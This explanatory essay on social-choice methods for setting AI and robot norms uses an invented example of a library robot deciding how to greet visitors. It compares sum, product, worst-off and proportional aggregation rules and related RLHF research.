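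Such a learner can even overrule a preference that every respondent shares. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a minimal example with one respondent, adapted here to greetings with two features, friendliness and quietness.

| Greeting | Friendliness | Quietness | Respondent's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
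| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, slightly quieter | -0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | about -0.01 |

The respondent gives friendliness a weight of 0.2 and quietness a weight of 1, and therefore prefers the quieter flat greeting to the ordinary flat one. The learner is trained on all three comparisons, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. It puts almost all its weight on friendliness, because that clearly separates the cheerful greeting from the other two. It then ranks the two flat greetings in the wrong order, even though it learned only from this respondent. When several people disagree, their conflicting answers limit the size of the weights in a similar way, so the same error can occur without an explicit cap.

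Earlier work had found this failure for scores that are weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible scores don't remove it. Polynomials of any fixed degree can violate unanimity by ranking an option below one that everybody likes less. They can also contradict majority preferences, even when those preferences form no cycle. Both failures can occur with only two features and three voters. Small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights can also violate unanimity.

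Changing the data works better, at least in theory. For weighted sums, and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which options can differ and the differences are all the same size, but pairwise majority can still fail. A library training a robot can choose which pairs to show people, so it could include many comparisons between quiet options instead of mostly comparing cheerful greetings with silence. But real options rarely fill the space of features evenly.

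Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, accept the data as it is and measure how far the scores must depart from a weighted sum. They add a separate adjustment to each option's score and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies unanimity and the majorities. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it but keep every unanimous preference. On the library's 100 ballots, the learner whose only input is noticeability agrees with every majority and needs no adjustment. If each group had one vote, majorities would rank the nod first, and its score would have to be raised.

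Each adjustment applies to only one option, so it can't help the robot judge a new behaviour. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the weighted sum itself for every preference it gets wrong, then uses only the weighted sum on new options. On real group deliberation data, it produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences than standard training, a useful improvement that still left most of the violations.

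## Bargaining, worst-off and proportional rules

A vote on complete norm sets can leave the same people losing every time, and averaging does not guarantee any group a tolerable result. To avoid these problems, a library could protect the worst-off group, look for a compromise that benefits every group, or give each group a proportional share of the decisions over time.

To protect the worst-off or reach a deal, the library needs to know how satisfied each group is with each option. In this example, it asks each group to rate its satisfaction from 0 (no better than having no agreement) to 1 (the group's favourite). As before, the numbers are invented.

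| Option | Day visitors (55) | Students (30) | Staff (15) | Sum over people | Product of the groups | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet aloud | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 61 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Nod | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 58 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Stay silent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The sum multiplies each group's satisfaction by its headcount. Greeting gets 55 × 1 + 30 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.2 = 61, which is the highest total, so the robot greets. The product, which John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950, multiplies the groups' satisfactions together. The nod gets 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.28 and wins easily. Multiplying over all 100 people instead of the three groups also favours the nod. The worst-off rule takes the lowest satisfaction in each row and picks the option where it is highest, which is again the nod. (The Borda count picked the nod too, but from rankings alone.)

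Adopting the most restrictive norm would silence the robot because the students object to greetings. The worst-off rule is less one-sided because it also counts the day visitors' disappointment with silence.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place the three rules on one scale using a number α that sets how much inequality matters. When α is between 0 and 1, the rule raises each person's satisfaction to the power 1 − α and adds the results, so a gain counts for less if the person is already well off. The rule is the plain sum at α = 0, becomes the product at α = 1 and approaches the worst-off rule as α grows. The nod scores higher than the greeting once α passes about 0.2, so the library would need to give inequality only a little weight to prefer the nod.

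The product rule and the worst-off rule can also disagree. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that the minimum can stay the same when someone other than the worst-off person gains. It can also stay the same when a better-off person loses. If the staff's satisfaction with the nod fell from 1 to 0.4, the nod's lowest score would still be 0.4, so the worst-off rule would still choose it. Its product would fall to 0.112, just below the product for silence.

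### Units and zeros

The product ranks options the same way whatever units each group uses, because it compares them by ratios. Moving from a greeting to a nod multiplies the day visitors' satisfaction by 0.4, the students' by 7 and the staff's by 5, which makes the product 14 times as large. If the students had answered on a scale from 0 to 10, their satisfaction would still rise sevenfold. But the sums would change, and silence would win with 320 to the nod's 247.

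The worst-off rule does depend on units, because it compares scores across groups to find who is worst off. If the students marked more harshly and gave scores a fifth as high, the lowest score from any group would be 0.02 for the greeting, 0.14 for the nod and 0.2 for silence, so the robot would stay silent. The rule therefore favours the group that is hardest to please, or that claims to be.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a compromise as the option with the highest minimum satisfaction, and argues that any theory of compromise has to compare satisfaction between people. Nash's rule is at least a partial exception because it needs no common unit of satisfaction, though it does need a defined zero point for each group.

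In bargaining, a group's zero point is what it gets if the talks fail, and the rule multiplies the groups' gains above that point. Suppose a quiet branch opens across the street, and moving there would give the students a satisfaction of 0.6. The nod is now worth 0.1 more to them than leaving, and silence 0.4 more. The products are 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.04 for the nod and 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048 for silence. The greeting is ruled out because the students would rather leave. The robot now stays silent because the students have a better fallback, although nobody's view of the three options has changed.

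The library's default can have an even stronger effect. If the robot stays silent whenever talks fail, the students already have their favourite option, so no deal can improve on it for them. If the factory setting were to greet everyone, the day visitors would be in the same position. A library that uses the product should set the zeros as carefully as the default. A neutral fallback, such as having no robot, seems fairer than either setting.

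People don't always think a good fallback should count. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked observers for the morally best way to split a fixed amount. When the two parties were negotiating, either with a take-it-or-leave-it offer or with the chance to trade with someone else, observers overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position, much as bargaining theory predicts. When the money was a donation, they instead favoured equality or redistribution. A public library's entrance hall looks more like the donation, since nobody has to bargain for anyone else's consent to use it.

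### What people choose as the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested the sum against the product directly. They asked people to imagine a health department choosing between three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". For example, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, and the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

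The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a chart-reading test that about 80% of candidates failed. Each version of the survey had 102 participants. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart, or both. The total area of the bar chart showed the sum, and the volume of the three-dimensional chart showed the product. The table gives the participants' choices when the two rules disagreed, out of 216 answers per version.

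| Visual aid | Product's choice | Sum's choice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |
| Area chart | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume chart | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both charts | 158 | 24 | 34 |

People preferred the proposal that was best under the product rule in every version, and most often when they saw the chart designed to illustrate the sum rule. Without charts, though, many seem to have struggled with the numbers. When the same proposal was best under both rules, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) picked it, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

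The evidence that this group preferred the product to the plain sum looks strong, but the study is weaker evidence for the product in particular. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. With a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, this rule made the same choices as the product in every scenario they analysed, so participants' answers can't distinguish the two. The phrase "best compromise" may also have nudged people towards balanced proposals. Every outcome was a gain of at least 1, so participants never had to consider what should count as zero.

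*Perceptions of Compromise* is a conference version of the same work, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

The researchers gave language models the same task, with written calculations in place of the charts. GPT-4 chose the product rule's option in 60 to 67 of 72 answers, depending on the version, and never chose the sum rule's. Claude 3 Opus was similar. But when both rules favored the same option, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers, so it probably wasn't using the product rule. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may answer differently.

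How often the choice of rule matters depends on the data. The sum and the product disagreed in about 17% of scenarios with randomly drawn outcomes. But they disagreed in only 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral situations, and in 0.7% of comparisons built from the Moral Machine.

### Protecting the worst-off across linked norms

A library with several linked norms needs a way to measure who is worst off. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same distance as distance-based merging, the number of statements on which a person and the chosen set disagree. It defines two rules. MaxHam picks the consistent set that brings the furthest person as close as possible. MaxEq picks the consistent set with the smallest gap between the closest person's distance and the furthest person's.

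The table applies both rules to the library's three linked statements and counts each group once. Each of the other three consistent sets differs from one group's report on three statements and from the other two groups' reports on one.

| Set (quiet hall, general ban, hall ban) | Distance to students | Distance to day visitors | Distance to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
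| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No, no, yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

MaxHam ranks these four sets equally, because in each one the furthest group disagrees with two statements. MaxEq chooses the last one, in which the hall is not a quiet area, there is no general ban, and the robot must still stay silent in the hall. It does so because the groups are all equally far from that set, each disagreeing with two of the three statements. Switching to any one group's own answers would satisfy that group completely and make no group worse off.

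Botan and colleagues accept that MaxEq can have this effect. In their example, a kindergarten teacher tries to avoid envy by buying toys that please all the children equally, and may end up with toys that none of them really likes. That might be sensible in a kindergarten, but a library seems to have little reason to want it.

Under both rules, people can gain by misreporting their views. Suppose the robot has four settings, which allow none, two, three or all six of a list of behaviours. A day visitor wants three allowed and a student wants none. Both rules choose two, which is one step from the visitor's view and two from the student's. If the visitor claims to want all six, both rules choose three, the visitor's true preference, because it is three steps from each report. Botan and colleagues prove that every rule with either egalitarian property can be manipulated.

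They also prove that under a rule that protects the worst-off, nobody can gain by refusing to answer or by giving the opposite answer on every statement. Rules that minimise the gap offer neither guarantee. This is a good reason to prefer MaxHam, though the protection is limited because people who want to influence a survey usually exaggerate instead, as the visitor did.

The rules based on satisfaction are also open to exaggeration. If the students reported 0.25 for the nod instead of 0.7, the product rule would switch to silence, by 0.12 to 0.10. The worst-off rule would keep the nod unless they reported less than 0.2. For two parties, a bargaining procedure called the "multimatum" avoids this problem. An arbitrator can run it without knowing what either side wants, and if both sides play rationally, they always reach the worst-off compromise. It might suit a negotiation between a student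 council and a visitors' association, but not a survey of 100 people.

### Sharing out the decisions

A library that makes many decisions can let different groups win different ones. Suppose it has 20 decisions to make about the robot, the three groups want different things each time, and everyone within a group agrees. Under majority voting, the day visitors win all 20.

The method of equal shares divides them in proportion. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, adapt it to decisions made one after another:

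1. Each of the 100 people gets one unit of play money.
2. Each decision costs 100/20 = 5 units.
3. For each option, its supporters would split the cost, and anyone who can't afford an equal share would pay what they have left.
4. The option that asks the least of any one supporter wins, and its supporters pay.

The day visitors pay only 5/55, or about 0.09 each, compared with 0.17 for a student and 0.33 for a staff member. The visitors win the first 11 decisions and then have no money left. The students win the next six and the staff the last three.

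| Rule | Day visitors | Students | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority each time | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal turns for groups | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Equal shares | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The order of decisions matters here, because the day visitors win everything on the first half of the list. A related method, sequential Phragmén, keeps a running total of each person's share of the decisions they have won and tries to keep the highest total low. It produces the same counts in the library example, but the students win the second decision and the staff win the fifth or sixth. It can also be used when the number of decisions isn't known in advance.

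Neither method requires anyone to define the groups, so splitting a group on paper doesn't change the result. Chandak and colleagues prove that under equal shares, if 30% of people share an acceptable option in every round, at least one of them will approve of 30% or more of the decisions. This favours organised minorities. If the 30 students backed six different options each time, with five students behind each, they would still win six decisions, but each student would like only one of them.

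The method also rewards compromise. If each decision had an option that both students and staff approved of, their combined 45 units would cover nine decisions that satisfied both groups. Simple turn-taking misses such options because the person choosing can ignore everyone else. In Chandak and colleagues' simulations, letting voters take turns gave the lowest average satisfaction of all the rules tested, in every setting.

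Another test of the idea used the Moral Machine data, with one model of preferences for each of 197 countries and 100 decisions chosen to provoke disagreement. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as a plurality vote 84% of the time. Five proportional rules gave more equal results and left the less satisfied countries better off. Sampling countries equally was therefore not enough to give them a proportional say. On ballots from US elections, proportional approval voting, which looks at all the decisions together, made satisfaction more equal with almost no drop in its average.

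These methods can also be manipulated, as can every proportional rule of this kind. Suppose everyone agrees on four of the 20 decisions. If the students pretend to disagree on those four, the other 70 people supply all the units needed to settle them, and the students still get the outcomes they want. The students save 6 units, enough to win one more contested decision.

### Where taking turns fails

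The robot can also divide its time between behaviours. In a ten-hour day, it could greet people for 5.5 hours, stay silent for 3 and nod for 1.5. If everyone were there all day, the average satisfaction would be 0.67 for day visitors, 0.46 for students and 0.44 for staff. The worst-off rule favours this timetable over nodding all day, because its lowest score is 0.44 rather than 0.4. The product rule favours nodding all day, which gives a product of 0.28, compared with about 0.14 for the timetable.

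A more general problem is that the product can be higher for a coin toss than for either of its possible results, while someone who ranks gambles by their expected value never prefers a toss to both results. Tossing a coin between greeting and silence gives expected satisfactions of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4, with a product of 0.132, compared with 0.12 for silence and 0.02 for greeting. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict. An arbitrator who ranks options and lotteries rationally can't always arrive at Nash's bargain, or at the one proposed by Kalai and Smorodinsky.

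Turn-taking is a bad idea for safety norms, because no group's fair share of decisions includes letting someone else fall. If 30% of people found spoken warnings annoying and won 30% of the decisions about them, the robot would leave 30% of wet floors unannounced. Turn-taking also fails blind visitors who use the greeting to find the front desk, since they need it every time they come. The basic methods also treat all decisions as equally important, so the students could win six that they barely care about and lose the one they do care about, on noise.

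Taking turns also makes the robot harder to predict. Regular visitors could learn a posted timetable, but someone who comes once a year would not know whether to expect a greeting. If the robot drew lots at each arrival, regular visitors would not know either.

A fixed rule can sometimes share decisions fairly. The angular mean of Baharav and colleagues does this because each bloc gets its way in some situations. This works only if the robot faces many varied choices, and it serves the worst-off less well than an adaptive rule does. In the kidney data with the two most divisive features, a rule that lowers people's weight each time they get their way agreed with the worst-served person on about 19% of orderings, compared with 0.8% for the angular mean.

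### Worst-group and proportional training of language models

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate model of each group's preferences, then trains a language model to raise the score of whichever group is least satisfied. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the method works less well when that group is small, because it has too little data to learn what the group wants.

In one test, a small model wrote film reviews for a simulated majority that wanted short reviews and a simulated minority that wanted short, positive ones. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 to 0.590. A model trained with perfect knowledge of both groups scored 0.808. Mukherjee and colleagues' own method learns what the groups have in common from all the data, and the minority's score under it fell less, from 0.725 to 0.687.

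The second test, on school mathematics problems, gave less clear results. The minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. When it supplied 5% of the data, its members preferred the new method's answers to the reference answers 25% of the time, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF. When it supplied 20%, MaxMin-RLHF led by 32% to 23%. Pooling data seems to help mainly when a group supplies little of it.

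Proportional training is harder to define. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes group preference matching, which requires a model to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to its share of the population. A chatbot could do this by answering differently in different conversations. A robot that did the same would greet 55% of arrivals, stay silent for 30% and nod to 15%, but the students by the door would still hear every greeting.

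The available data also fit proportional rules poorly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that researchers have usually defined proportional representation for approval ballots or full rankings. Training data for language models mostly consist of single choices between two answers, often with no record of who made them, so a developer may not be able to tell which groups exist, let alone whether each is getting its share.
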